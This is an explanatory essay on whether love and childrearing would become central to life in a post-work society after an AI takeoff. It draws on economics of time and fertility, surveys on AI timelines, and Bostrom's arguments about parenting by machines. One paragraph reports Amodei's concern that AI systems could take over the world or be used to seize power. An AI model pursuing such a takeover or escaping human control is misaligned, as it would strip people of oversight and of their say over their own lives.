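# Would romance and childrearing become the centre of human life after an AI takeoff, and how could a post-work future be planned?

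## The claim and what it assumes

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, fast or slowly, and transforms the economy. Many people who expect a takeoff, and expect it to go well, think it would produce a post-work society, in which most adults do not need paid work to live or cannot get it. The usual prediction is that romance, childrearing and friendship, which now have to fit around jobs, would then become the centre of life.

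In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (Asterisk, September 2026), Clara Collier calls this claim an "emerging consensus". Collier leans towards believing it but does not look forward to such a future, because communities where standing comes from family and personal ties have tended to be narrow and to police their members.

In an August 2025 podcast interview, the Indian businessman Nikhil Kamath asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, about the future of marriage, religion and children. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on How to Win When AI Changes Everything* (2025), Altman hoped that family and community would become "far more important" after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He said both had been in retreat, though he was not sure why, and that people might turn back to them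 with more time and resources. As evidence, he said that he had recently become a father, and that everyone he knew with both a great career and a family was glad of the family or ranked it far above the work. That group leaves out everyone who never had children, so it is a poor guide to what a whole population would do with free time.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better or nobody pays for it. He observed that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and it does not seem to bother them much. They also enjoy things that have no economic value; his own examples are video games, swimming, walking outdoors and talking to friends. Meaning, he thought, "comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not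 from economic labor."

Amodei's examples support the idea that people can enjoy life without being paid or being the best. They give much less support to his claim about relationships, which he offered as an opinion, and most of the pastimes he lists can be done alone. He also expected people to spend years on very difficult projects for the sake of accomplishment, and those projects would compete with family life for time. He acknowledged how little he knew about this, and supposed that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless.

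### Three conditions

Collier qualifies the consensus with two provisos, that people are still alive and that they are not the subjects of some high-tech feudalism. More fully, the forecast assumes that humanity keeps control of its AI systems, that machines can do nearly all the work, and that the wealth reaches nearly everyone. It predicts that, under these conditions, people would choose love and childrearing over the other things they could do.

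Forecasts about family life after a takeoff mostly set aside the risk that AI systems, or people using them, will seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. He thinks such a "country" of AI systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if that were its goal. He rejects the view that training must produce power-seeking AI, but he thinks the danger is real because AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He also worries that a government or company could use AI to seize power.

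Whether machines will do nearly all the work is in dispute. The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they will not replace people the way engines replaced horses. Humans can use new technology and capital, which horses could not, and humans will own the AI systems and spend part of the gains on things that other humans make. Another argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. One objection, which the essay's writer accepted, is that comparative advantage guarantees a person some work but not enough pay to buy food. Amodei goes further, arguing that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even tiny costs of doing business could make the trade not worthwhile. Some jobs might survive in what the economist Alex Imas calls the relational sector,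 goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. If wages fall very low, ordinary people's lives will depend on who owns the machines.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on wealth being shared. Altman expects redistribution to increase as society gets richer, and he guesses that countries will try sovereign wealth funds, versions of universal basic income (a regular unconditional payment to everyone) and distributing computing power. In 2024 Amodei called the economic question harder than the question of meaning. By 2026 he was citing figures on the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of US output in his day, which would be some $600 billion now, and Elon Musk, at roughly $700 billion, has already passed that. Amodei also argues that democracy rests in part on the economy needing the population. This puts the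 forecast's conditions in conflict, because once machines can do nearly all the work, people have the free time it requires but have lost the leverage with which they might have claimed a share of the wealth.

### The prediction

Even if all three conditions hold, people might still centre their lives on something else. In the same interview in which he hoped for a return to family, Altman called human demand and the appetite for status games "pretty limitless" and expected people to find new things to compete over. He also admitted that he does not know why family and community retreated, which weakens the case for a return. Abundance might reverse the retreat if the cause was a shortage of time or money, but it might not if people came to want different things or stopped meeting each other.

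Another possibility is that nothing fully replaces a job. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, considers how governments could respond. If work gives people only income, a basic income can replace it. If work is also an important source of meaning with no substitute, governments may want to protect jobs, for example by guaranteeing one to everybody who wants it.

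A direct forecast about relationships is less hopeful. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), whether AI would make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of the experts expected people to get worse at it, as did 67 per cent of the general public and 51 per cent of the superforecasters. The question did not assume that anyone had stopped working, so the answers do not refute Altman, but they show that the hopeful view of relationships is far from a consensus among people who follow AI closely.

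In the most famous forecast of this kind, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought a fifteen-hour week would then be enough to satisfy most people's need for something to do. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above others. Enough wealth could meet the absolute needs, but the relative ones might have no limit. He looked forward to the leisure with "dread", feared a general nervous breakdown, and judged that most of the idle rich of his day had failed to find a good way to live. He wrote of cultivating the art of life and did not single out family as the thing that would fill the time. Friedman (2015), in *Work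 and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, notes that Keynes predicted both fast-rising productivity and a much shorter week. The second prediction failed, because higher output did not by itself lead to more free time. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the gains from productivity after that, according to *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary.

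### Three measures of "the centre of life"

Whether love and childrearing have become the centre of life could be measured by the hours people give to partners and children, by how important people say these are, or by the share of adults who form couples and raise children at all. People who make the forecast rarely say which they mean. Altman's talk of creating families is closest to the share of adults who do so. Amodei's remark about meaning concerns importance, so Amodei could be right even if the birth rate kept falling.

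Two measures of how central family life is, the share of adults raising children and the average time adults spend raising them, can move in opposite directions. Suppose eight in ten adults raise children and each spends ten hours a week on it. The average across all adults is eight hours. If only five in ten raise children but each spends twenty hours, the average rises to ten.

The importance people give to something can differ from the hours they spend on it just as easily. A surgeon who works sixty hours a week may sincerely call her children the most important thing in her life. Stated importance is also partly a ranking, so if people no longer have paid work to name, family moves up even if nobody's feelings change. A strong version of the forecast needs all three measures to rise, while a weak version, that people would spend more time with the families they already have, needs only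 the hours to rise.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No country is near a post-work society. US unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, though employers shed 6,000 jobs in a month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, as CBS News reported in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in the month and 1 million over the year. The rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, so a country could move a long way towards post-work life without unemployment rising much. However, nothing in the November figures shows that AI caused the departures, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs.

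Anthropic's staff report larger gains from AI than US workers do, and expect it to be able to do more of their work. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already writing much of the company's code, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of the adults said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, against 5 per cent of US workers. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and the average share of their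 own work that people thought AI could do by 2030 as 28 per cent among employed adults and 75 per cent among staff.

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each. The wider public seems to reason in the same way. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults, which found that people expect AI to speed up the economy without adding jobs.

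The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

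Part of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the difference in questions. Anthropic's staff were predicting what AI could do in their own jobs, many of them in software, where it is strongest. The panel had to consider every desk job in the economy, and even its milestone leaves out plumbing, nursing and most of the other physical work that machines would need to do in a post-work society. Still, there is some reason to think the panel's forecasts were too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers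 behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

The range of predicted dates matters for a forecast about families because it affects who would first live without work. If the laboratory staff are right, these people are already adults with habits formed around jobs, and some already have partners. If the later dates are right, many of them have not been born yet.

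### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can observe a society that has stopped working because of AI, so researchers have to study people whose lives resemble one part of it. Comparing people who have jobs with people who do not can mislead, because the two groups differed before anyone lost a job. Illness, for instance, can end both a job and a marriage. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event that changes some people's lives much as a random draw would, such as a lottery win or a factory closure. Lottery winners and losers both bought tickets, and chance separated them, so if the winners later marry more often or work less, the money is the likely cause.

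A plant closure or a lottery win isolates a cause, but it changes life for a few people while everyone around them carries on as before. A worker who loses his job when a plant shuts still lives among people who expect able adults to work, and his friends are busy during the day. After a takeoff his friends would be free too, and not having a job might carry no shame, so studies of the unemployed may make a post-work future look worse than it would be. Studies of lottery winners can make it look better than it would be, because a winner becomes richer than his potential spouses and his rivals for them, an advantage he wouldn't have if everyone got the money.

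## What economic theory predicts about work, time and children

The forecast that romance and childrearing will become the centre of life assumes that people will stop working. Some economists doubt that they would, even if machines could make everything. Alex Imas, the University of Chicago economist who named the relational sector and directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects many jobs to survive because customers will want a person to do them. If he is right, family life will still have to fit around work after a takeoff.

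### Why jobs might move instead of disappearing

Imas's *What will be scarce?* begins with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent now. Machines made farms far more productive and food became cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into factories and then services to produce them. Economists call this structural change. Part of it is a price effect, because cheaper food took up less of the budget. The rest is an income effect, because people became richer and richer people want different things. Imas relies on an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects account for over 75 per cent of past structural change.

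He expects AI to make most goods cheap, as tractors did with wheat, except those whose value depends on who made them. People would then have money to spare, and would spend it the way rich people do now. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Demand would therefore shift towards nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and craftspeople. Their work would also become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, since a machine could not take it over without removing part of what the customer is paying for. So this relational sector, which already employs nearly 50 million people in the US, would take a growing share of both spending and jobs.

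Imas's favourite example is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated its cafés, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. He also thinks a job can be partly relational. A doctor, for example, might leave the paperwork, and perhaps the diagnosis, to AI and be paid for sitting with the patient and explaining the result.

Imas accepts that workers as a whole may get a smaller share of national income. He thinks his argument fits rich countries best, because many poor countries depend on making commodities for rich ones. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, Imas still fears a collapse in demand if automation moves faster than workers and institutions can adjust.

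The history of farming shows that people find new things to buy. It isn't evidence that they will pay for a human when a machine could do the job, because services grew when no machine could teach a class or nurse a patient.

### Experiments on exclusivity and AI-made goods

Imas's evidence that people would pay comes from experiments. He thinks people want things partly because others want them and cannot have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy because it rests on comparison. Imas and Madarász tested the idea in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023) by asking 118 people, in groups of four, six or eight, to write down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. A randomly drawn price then decided who bought, so nobody gained by understating their limit. In some groups the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median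 offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not.

In a second experiment, 274 people bid in an auction for a single T-shirt. Barring some of them at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, although having fewer rivals would normally push bids down. Barring the people who liked the shirt least had much less effect. In a third study, run online with 446 people and an art print, bids rose with the number of people who might be shut out, except when bidders knew that those people wanted the print no more than the bidders themselves did. Among bidders who knew that the others wanted it at least as much as they did, about half showed this preference, 29 per cent were indifferent and 20 per cent leaned the other way. In a fourth study, with 100 people, the prospect of excluding 40 per cent of them raised the median offer from $4 to $6, an increase of 50 per cent, though Imas's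 essay describes it as nearly a doubling.

Because exclusion was random and bidding was anonymous, these results are hard to explain by showing off or by a belief that scarce goods are better. But the stakes were a few dollars, and none of the four experiments varied whether a human or a machine had made the good. Imas and Graelin Mandel later asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had gone into them. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art and 21 per cent to the value of AI art. Imas gives no sample size. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he described the result differently, saying that the price of the AI print was the same whether there was one copy or 500. He also said that people valued a sole human-made print much more than a sole AI one.

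Other experiments suggest that people overstate how much they care whether a human or an AI wrote something. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the opening of a short story, told them that either a human or an AI had written it, and measured how much money and work they would give to read the end. People rated the story lower if they thought it was by AI, but they paid and worked just as much for it. Yet afterwards almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for an AI story.

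### Too many sellers, and machines that pass as human

Even if people do prefer human services, there may be more sellers than buyers. Patel suggested to Imas that money would drain out of the human economy, because people would pay each other for coffee and concerts but also buy machine-made goods, and automated factories would not buy human services in return. Imas replied that economists have been bad at such forecasts. David Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over the jobs of his day, but he was wrong to expect mass unemployment.

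Reputation is another limit. One reader of Imas's earlier essay, *Someday we will all be artists*, replied that AI would let more people make art, but fewer would win lasting recognition as artists. Imas answered that critics think too much about artists, and that most relational work is more like serving coffee or nursing.

But personal services also use up the customer's time. An hour with a therapist takes an hour from the patient. If every adult sold twenty hours a week of one-to-one service, people would have to spend about twenty hours a week per adult receiving it. A teacher with thirty pupils uses thirty hours of other people's time for each hour of her own. Handmade goods avoid this limit, since a tailor may spend forty hours on a suit that takes a minute to put on. So does care for people who need company or watching all day, such as the very old and small children. If paid human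 work survives on a large scale, much of it may be childcare.

People may also mistake AI work for human work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were by humans or AI. The median person got 60 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both made by AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was by a human if it was their favourite, and at least a third of those who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made. In a pretest by researchers at Columbia Business School, people generally could not tell AI work from human work even when they felt sure they could.

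Customers who want human work therefore need a trustworthy label, or the premium will go to the sellers who fake human work most convincingly. Faking is a serious problem for pictures, music and text, but a smaller one for bedside nursing, at least until robots look and move like people.

### What stays scarce

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, thinks a taste for human work will slow the fall in labour's share of income but not stop it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he starts by showing how Imas could be right. In his example, a person's satisfaction is u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so this person cares little for human services. But as K grows, an extra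 machine-made good comes to add almost nothing, and the price of these goods falls faster than their quantity rises. If L stays at 1, human work gets 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10.

Trammell thinks this will not happen, mainly because people keep inventing things to want. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they can use and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People became vastly richer, but they spent the money on new goods such as cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Human services also compete for spending with other things that machines cannot multiply, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment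 and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent.

Imas and Trammell both cite research by Joachim Hubmer. At any given time, richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce, as Imas would expect, but labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that today's billionaires are a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend once they are equally rich, because there will be new things to buy by then. Imas thinks they are asking different questions, since he wants to know which sectors will employ people and Trammell wants to know what share of total income workers will get. Both questions matter for family life. A thirty-hour job takes thirty hours from a family however small a part of the economy it is, but people with a large income from other sources have less reason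 to take such a job.

Time is also scarce. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, including many he would mildly enjoy, because they use up an evening. In a second formula, he lets people divide their time between human services and machine-made pleasures. Once an hour of machine-made pleasure is better than an hour of human services, people spend no time on human services, even free ones. This result depends on his assumption that the hundredth hour of an entertainment is as good as the first. Since people get bored, they would probably mix the two. He applies the same idea to children. The state could cover every expense, but raising a child "is only about as fun as it ever was", while other ways to spend time keep improving.

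### The price of a child

Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) trace a large literature on the long fall in births to the 1960 work of Gary Becker, a Chicago economist. This literature explains the fall by the rising cost of parents' time and by a trade-off between quantity and quality, in which parents have fewer children and invest more in each. In a 1965 paper, Becker treated activities in general as combinations of goods and hours. The full price of an activity is the money spent on goods plus the hours multiplied by the value of an hour, which is the wage for someone who could be earning.

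Suppose raising a child takes 1,000 hours of a parent's time and $15,000 of goods a year, a serious hobby takes 1,000 hours and $3,000, and the parent could earn $30 an hour. Either one means giving up $30,000 in earnings, so the full price is $45,000 for the child and $33,000 for the hobby. If the wage falls to zero, the full price is just the price of the goods, $15,000 for the child and $3,000 for the hobby.

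| Value of an hour | Child, per year | Hobby, per year | Child's price divided by hobby's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (the wage) | $45,000 | $33,000 | 1.4 |
| $0 | $15,000 | $3,000 | 5 |
| $50 (no wage, but better things to do) | $65,000 | $53,000 | 1.2 |

Without a wage, the full prices of the child and the hobby both fall by $30,000. The child now costs a third of what it did and the hobby an eleventh, so the child has become more expensive relative to the hobby. Children do become cheaper relative to pleasures that take a lot of money and little time. A cruise that takes 100 hours and $10,000 has a full price of $13,000 at the old wage and $10,000 with no wage, so a year of raising a child goes from costing about three and a half cruises to one and a half. But free time lowers the full price of every activity that takes many hours, and raising children has to compete with music, sport, gardening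 and video games, most of which need less money.

An hour still has value when nobody will pay for it, because the day has only 24 hours and an hour spent with a baby cannot be spent on anything else. The value of an hour in its best other use is called its shadow price. This could rise after a takeoff, because someone with plenty of money and no more hours than before would give up a lot of money for an extra hour. If better alternatives make an hour worth $50, the child costs $65,000, more than when the parent had a job. If an hour is worth even more, the $12,000 difference in goods hardly matters, and the choice depends mainly on how a person would rather spend the 1,000 hours.

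Parents do not share those hours equally. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (Yanagimoto, 2026) finds in Japanese survey data that, about a year after a first birth, women spent 59 more hours a week on housework and childcare, 25 fewer on paid work and commuting, and 34 fewer on leisure. Men spent 8 more hours on housework and childcare and 7 fewer on leisure. A woman without a job would have no paid hours to give up, so all 59 would come out of her leisure unless her partner or a machine did more.

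Machines might well do more. If they cut the parent's hours from 1,000 to 500, and an hour is worth $30, the child would cost $30,000, less than the hobby. This is the clearest way AI could make children cheaper relative to other ways of spending time. It would work only if parents didn't put the saved hours back into childcare, which they might do if they decided that a good parent does more.

### More money and better entertainment

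A rise in wages affects the decision to have children in two opposite ways. It makes parents richer, so they can afford more children (the income effect), but it also increases the earnings they lose for each hour away from work (the price effect). Births have fallen in many countries as pay has risen, which suggests that the price effect has been stronger, although parents have also used some of the extra money to spend more on each child. *On the Trends of Technology, Family Formation, and Women's Time Allocation* models Japan and attributes a significant part of the fall in births and marriages there to women's rising wages, which increased the earnings lost by having children and gave women less economic reason to marry.

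In a post-work society, money would come from dividends or public payments, so people would get richer without the higher wages that increase the earnings lost by spending time on children. This is the best argument economic theory offers for the forecast that romance and childrearing would become the centre of life. On its own, the extra income points towards more children, but the theory does not predict how many more. The argument is weaker for marriage, because someone with a secure income does not need a spouse's.

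Better entertainment has the opposite effect, because it makes each hour of free time more valuable. Yanagimoto built a model in which single people meet at random, marry if both agree, and then bargain over how to divide their leisure. In the model, games and social media benefit single people more than couples, who have to give up some of their time to each other and to children. Yanagimoto fitted the model to Japan in 2019–2023 and used it to look back at 2005–2009. With changes in women's wages and household roles also included, the model accounted for 73.1 per cent of the fall in fertility and 21.1 per cent of the fall in marriage between the two periods. Leisure technology was the largest factor in the fall in fertility.

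But the model does not measure the quality of games. It allows people to value leisure more over time and attributes the change to technology, so it cannot separate better games from anything else that made free time more attractive. It also excludes divorce and births outside marriage, although the latter made up only 2.4 per cent of Japanese births in 2020. Some more direct support comes from Yukawa's *The Effect of Recreational Goods Price on Fertility*, which found in Japanese household data that cheaper recreational goods contributed to the decline in births. In a 2021 survey of single Japanese people aged 25 to 34, about a quarter also said they had not married because they wanted to enjoy their hobbies, though the most common reason was that they had not met the right person.

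### Losing income and losing purpose

Prices and incomes don't capture what people get from work besides pay. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson separates the loss of income from the loss of these other benefits, which people tend to conflate when they worry about AI. A society can replace lost income by sharing the gains from AI. Life satisfaction rises with income, both within and between countries, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a given amount of growth does more good if it is widely shared.

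The other loss is purpose, and money helps much less with that. In Gallup polls from 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappeared once researchers accounted for religion. The Japanese government has asked people about *ikigai*, the sense of having something to live for. People with higher incomes report slightly more of it, but volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more. This gives the forecast some support, since people could do more of both without jobs, but a basic income would not by itself get them to do so.

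Stevenson's closest precedent is the mid-twentieth-century housewife, whose work was partly taken over by machines. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners did not free her time at first, because people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together did decades later. Many of these women had a home, children and a husband's income but still felt that their lives lacked purpose. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century.

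This counts against the idea that people relieved of necessary work will be content with family life, although the comparison is imperfect. Jobs offered those women their own money and a standing that law and custom had long denied them. After a takeoff, there might be no such jobs for women or men. Stevenson draws a similar warning from men who lost steady work as manual jobs declined. Many also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents and neighbours, even though they had more time for them. In her view, societies have to give these roles more recognition if they are to replace a career.

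### What people will want

These theories take people's wants as given, and much of the disagreement is about what those wants will be. Imas assumes that people will go on valuing human company, while Trammell assumes that machines will keep producing new things people like better. In his interview with Patel, Imas suggested that evolution might favour a preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a mate and have children than people who are happy with an AI. Patel answered that this depends on how reproduction happens. Even if Imas is right, selection takes many generations, far longer than most forecasts of a takeoff allow.

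Becker's theory has the same gap. It can compare the time and money a child takes with what a hobby takes, but it doesn't explain how much people want children, which can change within a decade. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) finds that people intend to have fewer children than before mainly because fewer of them believe a man or a woman needs children to lead a fulfilled life. Growing conflict between work and family, which a post-work society would remove, played only a minor part.

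## Would love and parenting still have a purpose?

Philosophers have asked whether there would be any point in raising children in a world where machines would do it better. The fullest treatment is *Deep Utopia* (2024) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher best known for *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on how AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, he supposes that AI goes right and asks what people would then have to live for.

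### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do the jobs, but people still have a good deal to do for themselves and one another. Nobody else can get fit or learn the piano for you. In deep redundancy, technology can replace even that effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, cites two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition your body while you sleep, and brain edits that add new skills without study. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

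He regards shallow redundancy as the easier problem, and his answer is a culture of leisure in which people learn to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy worries him more. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside.

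Forecasts about family life after a takeoff are usually about shallow redundancy, but Bostrom's deeper worry is relevant too. Childcare, teaching and nursing are jobs, so machines that can do nearly all paid work can also look after children, including at home. Unless parents insist on humans, as Imas expects customers to do for many services, childrearing could become redundant in the deep sense long before exercise or piano practice does.

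### The argument against raising your own child

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could build a "perfect parent substitute". Once it had, he writes in a passage that Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes, "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing some of the parenting yourself. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. With mature technology, a machine could do every part of looking after a child better than the child's parents.
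2. So when a parent does something the machine would have done better, the child ends up slightly worse off.
3. Leaving a child worse off than it needed to be, when better care was available, harms it.
4. A parent who loves a child will not harm it for the satisfaction of doing the job personally.

If all four are true, loving parents will hand their children over to robots. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the clearest account of the last step in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026). As he explains Bostrom's thought, if you will snap at your child and the robot will not, only selfishness would make you get in the way.

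Even if children need imperfect parents, who get tired and have to say sorry, those parents wouldn't have to be human, because a machine could have faults too. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review of the book, describes the AI nanny as "flawed in all the right ways".

The step from better care to a better-off child is weaker. A machine may give a better bath and tell a better story, but it cannot give the child an evening with her father. Suppose an evening with the machine is worth 10 to the child, and the same care from her father is worth 9. If having her own father there is worth another 2, his evening comes to 11 and she is better off with him. The argument succeeds only where the gap in quality is bigger than the value of having the parent there, and Bostrom himself says the harm is slight. Lederman similarly argues that much of the work of care, unlike curing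 a disease, meets small needs, and that the good of helping each other might well outweigh doing it worse than a robot. Where the gap is large, as with a dangerous fever, parents already let a doctor take over.

Bostrom's idea of harm is also very demanding, because it compares the parent with the best care available. By that standard, a mother who reads aloud badly harms her child if a good actor's recording is available. Many people don't judge parents that way. Rodriguez and Wiblin, who host the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed an informal poll Wiblin had run about bringing in "some sort of supernanny" whose company the child found more enriching and enjoyable. The answers spread almost evenly from good parenting to very bad. The poll is only a rough guide, but about half the respondents objected even though the child would have enjoyed the supernanny's company more.

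Parents' own interests also count. Few people think parents harm a child when they leave her with a babysitter who is less capable than they are so that they can enjoy an evening out. It would be strange, then, to object when parents look after a child themselves because they enjoy it.

### Old relationships and new ones

In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom replies to his own argument. Bi asked him to imagine an AI that was better than a parent at changing nappies, teaching and emotional support, and bet that most people would still not hand over the role completely. Bostrom agreed that relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. He said that continuing an existing relationship between two people has a value of its own, which would be lost if a robot took over, even if the robot did everything better or nobody could tell the difference.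 Someone else would really be in the parent's place, which is already a loss for anyone who cares about truth in relationships.

Bostrom's reply works well for a father and his five-year-old, who have five years of history together. But a newborn has hardly any history with anyone. If a machine did all the caring from the first day, after two years the child would have a history with the machine and not with the parents, and the reply would count against parents who then wanted to take over. Parents might answer that the tie begins with pregnancy or shared genes, but adoptive parents have neither, and few people would say they lack a reason to begin a relationship with their child.

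Romance is harder still, because two strangers have no relationship to continue. Bostrom's reply gives no guidance to a single woman of thirty choosing between dating a man she has never met and talking to an AI that is kinder and funnier. He seems aware of the difficulty. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that some AI companions might be better friends, as some people are, and wondered whether the belief that people should spend their time with real humans would prove to be a hang-up of his generation. He added that he was not recommending this. So his reply supports marriages and families that already exist when the machines arrive much more than later ones, but the strong version of the forecast needs new couples and new children.

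The argument could extend to new relationships. A thirty-year marriage has to begin with a first date, so anyone who values the marriage has a reason to go on the date. But someone could also spend thirty years with a machine, and the argument doesn't give them a reason to choose a person instead.

In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, a chapter on law, Cheong (2026) argues that states should not extend marriage to AI companions even if they become far safer, more reliable and more emotionally capable than today's. Marriage creates obligations on both sides, joins two families and makes each partner vulnerable to the other. An AI companion depends on a company that supplies the model, decides what it may express and can alter it or shut it off, which makes the relationship "a subscription rather than a bond tested by time". These considerations apply as much to a new couple as to one married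 for fifty years. Some would weaken if an AI had interests of its own and its maker could no longer rewrite it. Joining two families would be harder for an AI to replicate.

Whether AI companions are conscious may matter too. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, said that talking to an AI without inner experience would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom answered that people might get used to talking to AIs and forget to ask whether they are conscious, and that some digital companions might be conscious.

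Bostrom's other source of purpose is what people want from each other. Suppose Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wishes that Anna herself would do something. Then Anna has a real purpose that no machine can take over, because Ben wants her to be the one who does it. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech, which disappoints the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Bostrom calls such ties "sociocultural entanglement" and counts them among five defences against a pointless life. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds the idea a little gimmicky and imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. But some of these wishes arise without being invented, as when a small child wants her mother or a husband wants to raise a child with his wife in particular. Wishes like these give existing couples a reason to have children, but they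 don't help two strangers who have not yet met.

### Three reasons to look after someone

A father may look after his daughter because she needs it, because she is his daughter, or because he enjoys it. Usually all three are true, and he never has to ask which one motivates him. Automation could meet her needs without him, which would leave only the other two reasons.

| Reason to care for someone | If machines do the jobs | If machines do nearly everything better |
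|---|---|---|
| Being useful to them | Earning for them ends; hands-on care still matters | Mostly gone, except where they want it from you |
| Being their parent or partner | Survives | Survives for existing bonds; new ones need a reason to choose a person |
| Enjoying it | Survives, with more time for it | Survives, but with better rivals |

Even in the milder case, parents would lose one way of being useful. Without a wage, they could no longer be breadwinners, a role Bostrom mentions people take pride in. Many of the men Stevenson describes, who lost steady manual work and then withdrew from their families, had lost that role. Their children still needed looking after, but caring for them did not automatically replace providing for the family as a way to be useful.

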